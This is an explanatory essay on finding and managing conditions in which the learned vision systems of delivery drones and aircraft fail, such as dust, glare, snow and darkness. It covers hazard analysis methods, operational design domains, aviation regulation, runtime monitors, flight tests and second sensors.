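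Even a complete file may omit the relevant conditions. NTSB Reports gives the light at Tolleson as "daylight", with no entry for glare or the position of the sun, which a reader has to calculate. At that date, time and place, the sun was about 39° above the horizon in the southeast, roughly 50° away from the drones' eastward course, so direct sun in a forward camera was unlikely unless its lens was very wide. The form comes from crewed aviation and also records the number of seats (none) and uninjured people (two).

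Labels in incident databases can inflate estimates of how often learned vision fails. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the Oregon crashes to an "AI malfunction". The monitor marks the summary as AI-generated, and its stated reason for including the crashes is that the drones are autonomous AI systems. The NTSB gave the probable cause as a false altitude indication after a software update. A count of such entries would therefore include a case in which no learned component is known to have failed. The entry also presents rain as a fact.

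Calculating an accident rate requires the number of flights. Amazon told reporters that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day and have delivered "hundreds of thousands of packages this year", according to Slashdot. At 6,000 flights a day, the drones would make about 2.2 million a year, so the current pace is probably recent, and the two figures don't give a reliable annual accident rate. Amazon has not published how many flights took place in dust or over snow, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate for either condition.

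Investigators could make vision failures much easier to identify by also publishing the last images before the event, the detector's output and confidence threshold, the exposure settings, the software version and the ODD entry for the conditions at the time. Operators can use the same data without waiting for an accident, by searching ordinary flights for cases in which two altitude sensors disagreed or a person appeared in the images after the detector had cleared the drop.

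## Finding missing conditions by hazard analysis, and what regulators require

Engineers use hazard analysis to look for missing conditions before a drone flies into them, whereas accident files and flight logs reveal them only afterwards. They divide the system into parts, go through these in a fixed order and ask how each could depart from what they expect. This requires no images, so they can find conditions that no dataset contains and that nobody has written into the operational design domain (ODD).

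### Guide words for cameras

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, dates from the 1970s and is common in chemical plants and similar industries. A team picks a parameter, such as the flow through a pipe, and combines it with short guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For each combination, the team asks what it would mean, what could cause it and what would follow. "Reverse flow" might suggest a failed pump. The guide words are meant to prompt ideas and discussion, according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016).

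*CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, adapts the method to computer vision. It treats vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches the camera, and an algorithm interprets the result. Anything that loses information along the way counts as a hazard. The paper divides this path into seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, which for the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles.

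To the seven standard guide words, the team added ten for space and time, such as "close", "in front of" and "faster". The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. At least three of the authors worked through each location, and the group then compared and discussed the results. The work took a year and produced 947 meaningful entries. Some combinations produced several entries and others none.

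### The delivery drone, cell by cell

The table applies the method to the delivery drone. Zendel and colleagues published general versions of the entries for the pool, the lens, the featureless snow and the failed lamp. The other entries combine the team's parameters and guide words in the same way.

| Location / parameter / guide word | Meaning for the drone | Hazard | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
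| Objects / reflectance / close | A pool or wet driveway fills much of the view | The detector marks a mirrored person as real | Data: people beside pools and wet paving, with only the real person labelled |
| Optics / aperture / where else | Low sun reflects between the lens elements | A bright ghost image looks like an object or covers one | Test: turn the camera slowly past the sun |
| Medium / particles / more | The rotors lift dust in the last few metres | A person loses contrast as the drone gets closer | Test: measure recall at several dust densities |
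| Object / reflectance / more | Snow makes the ground far brighter than a lawn | The camera lowers its exposure and dark coats lose detail | Data: labelled people on snow in many gardens |
| Object / texture / no | Fresh snow has no visible detail | Position tracking finds too few points | Limit: no descent over snow without satellite positioning |
| Light source / intensity / faster | An eclipse cuts daylight tenfold in half a minute | Exposure control or a night mode reacts wrongly | Test: dim the lights in a hall. Limit: pause flights during totality |
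| Light source / intensity / temporal aperiodic | A yard lamp fails without warning | The detector returns no boxes, as it would for an empty yard | Limit: no drop below a set light level |

Each entry still needs numbers. "Collect dusty images" is too vague to check, because a team could satisfy it with one photograph of a light haze. A better version divides dust into four bands by the share of light that gets through, and requires 300 independent images of people in each band, or 1,200 in total. That would be enough to estimate recall in each band to within about six percentage points. The densest band in which recall is still acceptable then becomes the limit in the ODD.

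The eclipse row shows how much the choice of guide word matters. "Less intensity" leads to dusk and night, which most teams would list anyway. "Faster" leads them to look for things that could darken a yard within a minute. They might think of a thundercloud or a doorway before an eclipse, but that doesn't matter much if they write the requirement in terms of the light that reaches the sensor. A drone that passes the dimming test can cope with the speed of an eclipse, even if nobody on the team thought of one.

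Anyone who already knows about eclipses can easily find a cell for one, so the table shows only that the method has a place for each condition. A team that started without a list of conditions might leave any of these cells blank. The HAZOP–UML paper acknowledges that success depends heavily on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together, and that there is no systematic method for adapting guide words to a new field.

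Each cell also describes only one deviation. Low sun and snow are in different rows, and nothing in the grid prompts the team to consider them together.

### What existing test sets lacked

Zendel and colleagues used their list to check three public test sets for stereo vision, which calculates distances from a pair of images. Six experts first reviewed the 947 entries, rejecting 552 as irrelevant to the task and keeping 289. They could not judge the other 106 from the images alone. They then searched each test set for at least one example of each hazard they had kept.

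| Test set | Scenes | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | Indoor | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | Indoor | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | Roads | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even if the three sets had no hazards in common, together they would cover only 58% of the list. Most of the hazards the experts found involved over- or underexposure, surfaces with little texture, or one object hiding another. All three sets lacked many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources together. Dust and fog are effects of the medium, so the audited 2D images of rooms and roads have much the same gap as the public drone datasets.

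Dataset size was a poor guide to hazard coverage. KITTI has more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) later listed the hazards identified in each of several stereo datasets, with the frame that contains each one. A similar list for VisDrone would let a developer quickly check whether the dataset includes snow.

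The experts could not judge 106 entries without more background knowledge. These were more than a quarter of the entries that might have been relevant. For drone images, a log of exposure settings, weather and sun position would supply some of that knowledge.

Zendel and colleagues then tested whether the hazards increased errors in stereo vision. They outlined the affected part of each image, ran six stereo algorithms and counted the pixels with the wrong distance. In all 18 pairings of an algorithm with a test set, the error rate was higher inside the outlines than over the whole image, by a factor of between 1.05 and 2.23. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the area didn't explain the increase.

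KITTI's results were erratic because so much of its reference data was missing. The true distances came from a laser scanner, which reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials also disturb. The scanner gave a distance for 46% of pixels overall but only 37% inside the outlines. Drone datasets can have a worse version of this problem. If an annotator cannot see a person through dust or glare, the person gets no label, and a detector that misses them has the same measured recall. To avoid this, a team can place dummies at recorded positions before flying.

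### Whether guide words find more than experience does

The error rates show that the listed hazards are real, but not that the list was needed to find them. Stereo vision engineers already know that blank walls and reflections cause trouble. Zendel and colleagues write that the guide words led analysts to interpretations they would otherwise have struggled to find. This is plausible, but they did not compare a team using guide words with a team relying on experience.

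A small study could make this comparison. Two groups of engineers could spend the same number of days on the same drone, one with the grid and one without. An outsider could later count how many of the conditions recorded in a year of flight logs each group had listed. At ten minutes per cell, working through all 884 cells takes about 147 hours.

The list has grown since publication to over 1,000 entries, according to a later thesis, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*. The original paper called the list unfinished and invited additions from testing and service. Both facts suggest that a year of expert work had missed some hazards, so it is better to use experience and guide words together.

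The accident records show that Amazon had planned for dust and Ingenuity's engineers for pebbly ground, so neither team's main problem was an unforeseen condition. The guide word "more" may still help in such cases if the team also applies it to conditions it already knows about.

Hazards can also occur together, which makes the list harder to cover. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) suggests using the whole checklist as a measure of test coverage, but warns of a combinatorial explosion. The 289 stereo hazards alone form 41,616 pairs. A drone team would have to choose perhaps the ten most important hazards and test those in pairs.

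### Starting from the command instead of the light

CV-HAZOP traces the path of light only as far as the algorithm, so it is little help in analyzing what the aircraft does next. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies guide words to a system's functions and the data passed between them, so it also covers errors such as late results.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, works backwards from unsafe commands to their causes. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and draws the control loop. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The analyst then looks for possible causes of each. Often the command would be correct if the controller's model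 of the world were accurate.

STPA suits the control loop of the hypothetical aircraft in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report that the FAA sponsored but does not treat as policy. The aircraft has cameras on its nose and both wings. After touchdown, neural networks use the images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and which way it is pointing, and an autopilot steers accordingly. Paul and colleagues assume the strictest level of design assurance (DAL A). Instead of STPA, they used a functional hazard assessment, an older method that lists how each function can fail and how serious the result would be.

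The command "steer left" is dangerous if the aircraft is already left of the centre line, and the autopilot would give it if the networks wrongly placed the aircraft to the right. In He and colleagues' simulated taxi runs, steering became unreliable in the afternoon, probably because the shadow of the aircraft's own wing fell across the view. An analyst who asked what could shift the apparent position of the line might have thought of that shadow. The CV-HAZOP checklist could also have led an analyst to it. *Our Annotaed Verison of CV HAZOP Checklist*, a copy with outside researchers' notes, includes a row for a light source whose position is unknown, which leaves an algorithm unable to relate a shadow to its source.

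Snow can hide the centre line from all three cameras at once, so comparing their estimates gives no protection. A network built to output a distance will output one whether or not a line is visible. Training on more snowy images would not fix this where the line is buried, so the design needs a separate output for "no line visible" and a rule for what the autopilot does then.

For the delivery drone, the command to examine is "release the package". This command is dangerous when a person is below, but the drone will issue it if the detector returns no boxes, which also happens when the detector is blinded. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022), from the University of York, notes that decision-making software has to treat the perceived world as the truth because it has nothing else to check it against. STPA therefore produces the requirement that, before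 a drop, the drone must have positive evidence that its camera could have recorded a person. A list of weather conditions would not produce this requirement, but STPA does not produce the list, so the analyst still has to think of conditions such as dust.

### Turning hazards into a written ODD

After listing the hazards, the team has to write them into the ODD and compare the data with the ODD. Devoid and Middendorf's *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* describes how the safety engineering company A-P-T Research does this. Its engineers first decide how deep the work must go, which they call the level of rigour. They then examine the learned component's role in the whole system, its operating domain, its data and the model itself.

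The operating-domain analysis establishes how far the domain extends, checks that the training and test data apply to it, and verifies that limits stop the system from working outside it. The data analysis covers the data's source, quality and quantity, and how engineers cleaned it. Checking the cleaning is valuable for drones because a team that discards blurred, washed-out or low-contrast frames as bad data may throw away its only images of dust and glare.

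Devoid and Middendorf propose handling gaps by updating the dataset or adding software guardrails around the model. They give no worked example, so the paper doesn't show how well the process finds gaps. They also attribute much of the difficulty to learned models giving different outputs for the same input, but a detector with fixed weights normally gives the same boxes for the same image. A team cannot, however, predict the detector's output for an image unlike those it has tested. The operating-domain analysis is the part of the process that deals with this.

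The DLR framework in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* separates the operational domain, which describes where the whole system works, from the ODD, which describes where its learned component must work as expected. The A-P-T process treats the two together. The DLR framework provides a table format for writing both and steps for getting from one to the other. For example, a delivery drone might be allowed to fly home in light snow even though its detector's ODD excludes snow on the ground. The drone may then fly over a snow-covered garden but not drop a package there.

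The DLR researchers tried their framework on a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its tables of advice, and obtained a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same use. But a collision avoidance system has only a few numerical inputs, while a camera has millions of pixels. A more detailed ODD can also still omit conditions. For example, it could divide rain into ten grades and leave out dust.

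*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the data a learned component may meet by whether it lies inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. One author works for a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, and others work for Thales and Airbus. Suppose the delivery drone's ODD allows up to 5 centimetres of snow. Images with 2 centimetres are inside it and belong in both the training and test sets. At 5 centimetres, a small error in the snow report can put the drone outside its limits, so the team needs additional tests at that depth. Images with 20 centimetres are outside the ODD, but the team still needs them to test whether the drone recognises such a yard and refuses the drop, as it must.

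### When the network's limits differ from the written ones

All these methods describe conditions in human terms. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue against relying too heavily on such descriptions. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the limits of what it handles well need not match categories such as "snow" or "dusk". They show a detector labelling street art on a building as a bus. No ODD would list street art as a hazard, and adding more weather conditions to the ODD would not have revealed the error. Worse, a careful ODD with matching data could make a team falsely confident.

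Ryan and McDermid propose to "interrogate" the trained network to find its actual operating domain, compare that with the written one, and use the differences in the safety analysis. They would retrain the network only if a difference is dangerous and no other measure deals with it more effectively.

The drone experiments give them a good deal of support. Steininger and colleagues' detector located drones better in fog, and Du and colleagues' detectors did worse by day than at night. In AegisBench, one detector missed far more people in dust than in smoke, although both reduced contrast about equally. An ODD with a single entry for "reduced visibility" would put dust and smoke in the same row.

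But the written ODD has uses that a map of the network's behaviour can't replace. An operator uses a forecast of conditions such as snow and wind to decide whether to fly, and a regulator has to know what the aircraft is for. Ryan and McDermid accept this to some extent, since their process begins with a human-written domain and then refines it. Questioning the network also requires inputs. A team with no real or synthetic images of snow can't use this method to learn how the network behaves over snow, so someone still has to think of snow first.

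Christensen and colleagues derive the ODD from recorded data, which answers only part of the objection. This reduces guesswork about which conditions occur together, but the resulting ODD describes the conditions in which the aircraft has flown, and a network can fail well within them.

Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible their approach is. Someone must translate the network's internal categories into terms a safety engineer can use, and every retraining may move the categories' boundaries. A team can already use a more modest version, measuring recall in narrow bands of each listed condition and redrawing the ODD wherever recall drops. Dust and smoke, for example, would be split if the detector performs differently in each. The team then examines the errors that no listed condition explains. This would not find every case of street art, but it uses the network's results to correct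 the human list.

### What EASA asks about data

The most detailed published guidance is the EASA concept paper on machine learning. Its objectives DM-08, on data, and LM-16, on the learning process, require applicants to show that their data is representative and that their verification is complete over the whole ODD, with no gaps that affect safety. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check each one, which is the idea behind the bin coverage described earlier.

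Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A dataset is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if its proportions resemble those in service. In the earlier example, a representative set of 10,000 images had only about ten dusty ones, and adding 1,200 more would raise the share of dusty images to over a hundred times what it is in service. The team can satisfy both requirements by measuring the error rate separately for each condition and weighting each rate by how often the condition occurs in service.

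Both demands apply only within the ODD, so a system can meet them and still have a specification gap. In a paper for aviation regulators from Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". The paper also suggests questions a regulator might ask that could expose such a gap: what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will notice data drift after deployment. An applicant could answer the first two with a hazard analysis.

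The EU funded a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to make the data objectives workable. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. According to EASA, the project aimed to identify concrete means of compliance, which are methods an applicant can use to show that it meets a requirement. It covered the completeness and representativeness of data, how well models generalise to new inputs, and how robust they are. DLR researchers were still proposing ways to define an ODD and measure its coverage in 2026, so it seems unlikely that MLEAP settled how to show that a camera's data are complete.

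### Where the rules stood in late 2026

As of September 2026, none of EASA's requirements for AI was binding. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and supports the use of AI in the aviation domains the Act identifies. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the AVweb journalist Matt Ryan (2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

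The first proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them, which EASA classes as levels 1 and 2. At level 2, AI may make decisions automatically, but a human oversees them. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention in real time. A drone that checks a yard and drops a package without human approval looks like level 3. If one supervisor watches 20 such drones, it is debatable whether that person oversees each drop. EASA first addressed level 3 in a draft third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), which it published in June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August.

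Industry is writing a standard to go with such rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, two publishers of aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, sets out a process for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee's slides from that month (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in June 2026 EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

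In the United States, the most important rule for delivery drones is Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025. An executive order called for a final rule by early April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The FAA missed that date, and a separate law sets a deadline of 7 December 2026. Matt Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the rule had been under White House review since July and was still there on 3 December.

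The proposal leaves much of the technical detail to industry standards that the FAA would accept. Manufacturers would show that their aircraft meet these standards, so the standards will largely determine whether anyone has to check a detector's training data for snow. Under the proposed right-of-way rules, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft near airports and over the most densely populated areas. There, a drone would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft by itself, and if it uses a camera to do so, avoiding a collision could depend on how well its vision system works in low sun. Ryan adds that the US Government Accountability Office has reported gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

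### Drones that fall outside these demands

Many drones would escape these requirements even if every proposal became law. In the EU, a drone under 25 kilograms that stays low and within its pilot's sight usually belongs to the "open" category, which needs no authorisation for each operation. Product rules apply to it, but no aviation authority reviews the training data behind its obstacle avoidance. In the United States, small drones that fly within sight under the existing Part 107 need no airworthiness certificate. Delivery fleets already in service fly under earlier approvals, so how thoroughly their data was audited depends on what the FAA asked for at the time and on the companies' own practice.

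The largest exception is for military, police, firefighting and search-and-rescue flights, which include the drones that most need to find people. The EU's basic aviation law does not apply to these flights, unless a member state chooses to apply it to the civilian ones. A mountain rescue team could therefore search a snowfield with a detector that was never trained on snow, and European aviation law would not require anyone to check.

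## Flight tests of monitors, second sensors and operating limits

Drones will sometimes fly in conditions missing from the training data, however carefully a team collects its images. The team then depends on safeguards such as software that withholds the detector's output, a second sensor, or a rule that keeps the drone on the ground.

### How monitors work

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD allows heights of 20 to 50 metres and the drone is at 60, the monitor rejects the detector's output, whatever the image looks like. Engineers can test such rules easily, and an operator can see which limit the drone broke.

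An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the training data instead. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe a basic version from DLR. It reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. It flags an image if a number falls in a range where the training set has very few examples. Four normal numbers can still form an unusual combination, so the team also uses the Mahalanobis distance D:

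D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x contains the image's four numbers, μ contains their averages in the training data, and Σ describes how they vary together. If bright training images usually have few edges, a bright image with many edges has a large D even if each value is common on its own.

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, too many for most statistical tests. One solution is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it; a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. But compression can discard the feature that makes an image unusual, so a normal result is weaker evidence than an alarm.

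*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes another type, the out-of-model-scope monitor, which checks the network's internal values or output for signs of error. This is useful because a network can handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

### What the drone does after an alarm

After an alarm, the delivery drone should first hold on to its package. It can then hover and take more images, which helps if a cloud of dust is drifting past. But when the drone hovers low over loose soil, its rotors keep the dust in the air, so climbing is better if there are no cables or branches above. Returning to the depot is usually the safest next step because staff can keep people off the landing pad. Landing immediately should be the last resort because the drone would have to find clear ground with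 the camera that caused the alarm.

Readings close to a limit can make the drone switch repeatedly between continuing and aborting, a problem Torens and colleagues mention. Using two thresholds reduces this switching. For example, the drone could suspend drops when the light is below 10 lux and allow them again only after the light has stayed above 15 lux for ten seconds.

Cima and colleagues doubt that a monitor and a fallback can replace assurance of the main system. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but stopping on a runway may be dangerous. A monitor that recognised every unsafe condition might need to be as complex as the network it checks, and even a perfect one would detect failures without preventing them. These objections are strong for an aircraft that has to land but weaker for a delivery drone with enough battery to fly home, because it can almost always refuse a drop safely.

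### DLR's flights over mannequins

DLR tested its monitors in October 2022 with a detector meant to keep air taxis from landing on people. The team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times over an airfield at Cochstedt, Germany, with mannequins on the ground. They had trained the detector on the wilderness photographs in HERIDAL and on images from earlier flights.

The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10° of vertical, all inside a geofence (a boundary on the map). Some flights were designed to break these limits. The drone flew at 80 metres and at 10 metres, reached 15 metres per second, and had its camera tilted by 45°.

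The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587. Over all the flights, the detector's precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.51. In the images taken within the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87, so the detector still missed about one mannequin in eight. The team had based the ODD's limits on the training data and engineering judgement, so the improvement is good evidence that a simple check of height, speed and angle can remove many bad inputs. The results group all the images outside the ODD together, whichever limit was broken, so they do not show which limit mattered most.

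For the twelfth flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera vertical, so it met every limit in the ODD. Brightness, saturation and entropy also looked normal. But the edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape on, compared with at least 0.1 on the comparison flights, so any threshold between those values would have caught the fault. Real dust builds up gradually on a lens and would be harder to separate from normal images. Fresh snow also has few edges, so this check might stop a drop over snow without showing whether the ground or the lens was the cause.

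The flights did not test the monitors in bad weather. DLR's operating conditions required daylight and good weather, but the ODD monitor measured neither, and the system accounted for light only through image brightness. The monitors displayed warnings on the operator's video and were not connected to the autopilot, so the flights show which images to reject but not whether an aircraft can respond safely by itself.

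### Earlier tests on runways and emergency landings

The Swiss company Daedalean had already studied out-of-distribution detection with two regulators, EASA and the FAA. The EASA project, in 2020 and 2021, led to the report by Cima and colleagues. The FAA project tested a camera-based landing system in Florida in March 2021, with FAA staff on board, according to a press release carried by AVweb (2022).

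The *VLS Project Report* by Daedalean and the FAA describes a detector that scores how unusual each input is and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. The unusual inputs in the test were objects that another network had mistaken for runways. At the chosen threshold, for every 1,000 valid inputs the detector rejected 36 and let through 14 of these false runways. Raising the threshold by about 60% reduced the rejections of valid inputs to 9 but let through 140 false runways. (These figures assume that the published "recall" is the share of valid inputs accepted, because otherwise it could not rise with the threshold.) The result is impressive for false runways but provides no evidence about dust or glare.

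In the same report, errors in the landing system's estimates stayed correlated for about three seconds, so not every video frame counts as a fresh check. DLR's detector processes up to 15 frames per second, and Torens and colleagues suggest that a drone could hover for a few seconds and check repeatedly. If the detector's errors stay correlated for as long as those of Daedalean's system, a five-second hover would yield up to 75 frames but fewer than two independent checks.

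*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) tested monitors for a drone making an emergency landing in a city. A network labels each pixel with a category such as road, building or vegetation, and software proposes landing spots away from roads, cars and buildings. The simplest monitor runs the network again on a full-resolution view of each spot. A stricter one also rejects a spot if safe and unsafe labels both score highly there. The strictest adds ten runs with random parts of the network switched off, to measure how much the results vary. If the monitor rejects every spot, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

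The team did not fly the system but tested it on 70 recorded images, adding faults by computer. In unaltered images, the simplest monitor caught 82% of unsafe spots and refused 10% of safe ones. In fog it caught 66% and refused 20%, and in motion blur it caught 94% but refused half the safe spots. The system accepts spots with people in them because the parachute slows the fall, so these figures do not measure how well it would protect people from a package.

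### Missed alarms and needless landings

The fog results can illustrate the choice a delivery operator faces. Suppose its drones attempt 10,000 drops in fog, 100 of them at unsafe spots, and its monitors have the same error rates as those of Guerin and colleagues.

| Monitor | Unsafe spots caught | Unsafe spots missed | Safe spots refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution check | 66 | 34 | 1,980 |
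| With the rule on conflicting labels | 78 | 22 | 2,990 |
| With repeated runs as well | 81 | 19 | 3,307 |

The strictest monitor catches about 16 more unsafe spots than the simplest one but also rejects about 1,330 more safe ones, or 85 for each extra unsafe spot it catches. If the drone responds to every alarm by landing nearby, the strictest monitor reduces injuries only if an unsafe drop is more than 85 times as likely to hurt someone as an emergency landing. If the drone flies home with the package instead, a false alarm mainly means a late delivery, and the stricter setting is much easier to justify. The operator therefore has to choose the threshold and the response together.

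Guerin and colleagues found a similar effect. In fog, their score for the safety a monitor adds was 0.099 for the simplest monitor and 0.067 for the strictest. If a monitor rejects too many good landing spots, the drone falls back on its default action, which is to descend by parachute from where it is.

### What monitors still miss

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor can check only the conditions listed in the ODD, and it may not be able to check all of those. The ODD of Dario and colleagues' runway detector requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the records for their images don't include weather or lighting, so the monitor checks only the aircraft's position and angles. When the team adds fog or blur to an image, those values don't change, so the monitor's result doesn't either.

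An out-of-distribution detector might catch the fog, but it also flags harmless novelty such as a brightly painted patio. Dario and colleagues use the four image properties from DLR and flag an image if any of them is extreme. If each threshold excludes 1% of the training images, the detector flags up to 4% of ordinary images. At Amazon's stated pace of nearly 6,000 flights a day, with one check per drop, that could mean about 240 needless alarms a day.

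A dangerous scene can also look familiar. If glare saturates 1% of an image with an average brightness of 128, the average rises only to about 129, even if the glare hides a person. Cima and colleagues recommend measuring brightness and contrast in separate parts of the image, which would reveal the saturated patch. They also warn that brightening a dark image doesn't restore its missing detail. Automatic exposure can give an image of a dim yard normal brightness but far more noise, so a monitor should also check the exposure time and gain.

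More recently, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, broke the internal values of a runway network into 512 recurring patterns. They call a pattern "contentful" if it occurs about equally often in images from four different sources, and "stylistic" if its frequency depends on the source. Their monitor accepts an image if enough of 34 selected patterns, most of them contentful, are present. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

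As in Daedalean's test, the images to reject were views without a runway, not runways in bad weather. The approach is also harder to apply to a delivery drone. A landing system can reject any image in which it finds no runway, but a drone checking a yard for people can't reject an image just because it finds nobody, since the yard may be empty. One solution is to put a printed marker at the drop point. If the drone could not recognise the marker, that would be a good reason to doubt that it could detect a person beside the marker. The marker should have low contrast, since a bold pattern may stay visible in dust that hides a dark coat.

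Networks can also estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies this to the predicted positions of points on a runway. Cima and colleagues caution that such estimates are meaningful only for inputs similar to the training data, so they are least reliable when the drone most needs them, in conditions missing from that data.

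A driving study shows that a monitor may add little protection. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained monitors to predict from weather, time of day and image quality when a detector would miss a vehicle. According to the abstract, their own design increased safety more than the alternatives did. But in the test on hazardous misses, it prevented no hazards, though it raised needless alarms on only about 3% of images. A neural-network monitor prevented about 85% of the hazards but raised needless alarms on 77% of images, so it did little better than rejecting images at random. The test included only about a dozen hazardous misses, too few to rank the monitors reliably.

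### Which second sensor helps in which condition

A monitor can only flag that the camera is unreliable, while a second sensor may still detect the person. The main candidates are thermal cameras, radar, lidar and event cameras. Each pixel in an event camera records changes in brightness instead of contributing to a full image at fixed intervals, so the camera works across a wide range of light levels. Few tests compare these sensors on one drone in the same weather, so the table is based partly on how each sensor works.

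| Condition | Thermal camera | Radar | Lidar | Event camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, glare | Helps, but reflected heat can mislead it | Helps | Helps, but wet surfaces may return no echo | Helps, but moving glints cause false signals |
| Airborne dust | Helps in thin dust | Helps most | Records false points in the dust | Little help |
| Snow on the ground | Helps, as people are usually warmer | Some help | Helps by measuring height above the snow | Helps if the person moves |
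| Darkness | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps only in dim light |

The field evidence is strongest for using thermal cameras in the dark. The Anti-UAV videos contain far more cases where only the thermal camera showed the drone than cases where only the ordinary camera did. But the solar park flights in Cyprus showed that reflected sunlight can produce false thermal detections.

Lidar's problems in dust are the best documented, through the building-site tests described earlier. Radar's longer wavelength passes through dust much better, but its coarse resolution makes it hard to tell a person from a garden chair. The argument for using event cameras when flying over snow or in dust is based mainly on their design.

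A second sensor adds little if it fails in the same weather as the first. Suppose a camera and a thermal camera each miss 3% of people in clear air and everyone in thick dust, and 2% of drops take place in thick dust. Each then misses about 5% of people overall. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person about 0.24% of the time. Instead, both would miss the same person about 2.1% of the time, nearly nine times as often, almost entirely because of the dust. A warm evening can have a similar effect, because as the light fades, paving that has been in the sun all day can be about as warm as a person's clothing.

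The software also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Requiring two sensors to agree makes sense before the drone shuts down its motors, as with the landing switches on Amazon's older drone. But a credible sign of a person from either sensor should be enough to stop a drop. This increases false alarms, which the operator has to account for when choosing the thresholds.

### Limits on light, dust and snow

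An operator can set a minimum light level by measuring the detector's recall in progressively darker yards. The limit depends on how much motion blur the detector tolerates, because shorter exposures need more light. In flight, the drone can cancel the drop if exposure and gain are at their maximum and the image is still too dark. This rule works for dusk, a failed lamp or an eclipse, even if nobody listed the cause.

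Dust limits are harder to enforce because an airport's visibility report may miss a cloud that the rotors have just stirred up. A lidar that suddenly records many points in empty air could warn of dust nearby, once tests have shown how such readings relate to the detector's recall. For snow, the operator can use weather reports to decide whether to launch and recent images to check whether the ground is still white. Snow can lie for weeks, so a ban that covers only snowfall would end too soon.

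### Entering new regions and seasons in stages

A company entering a new region can first fly the sensors without dropping packages, then allow drops while a person checks the images, and only then let the drone make drops without that check. Sensor flights in the dusty season might have revealed Amazon's altitude-sensor problem in Arizona before deliveries began.

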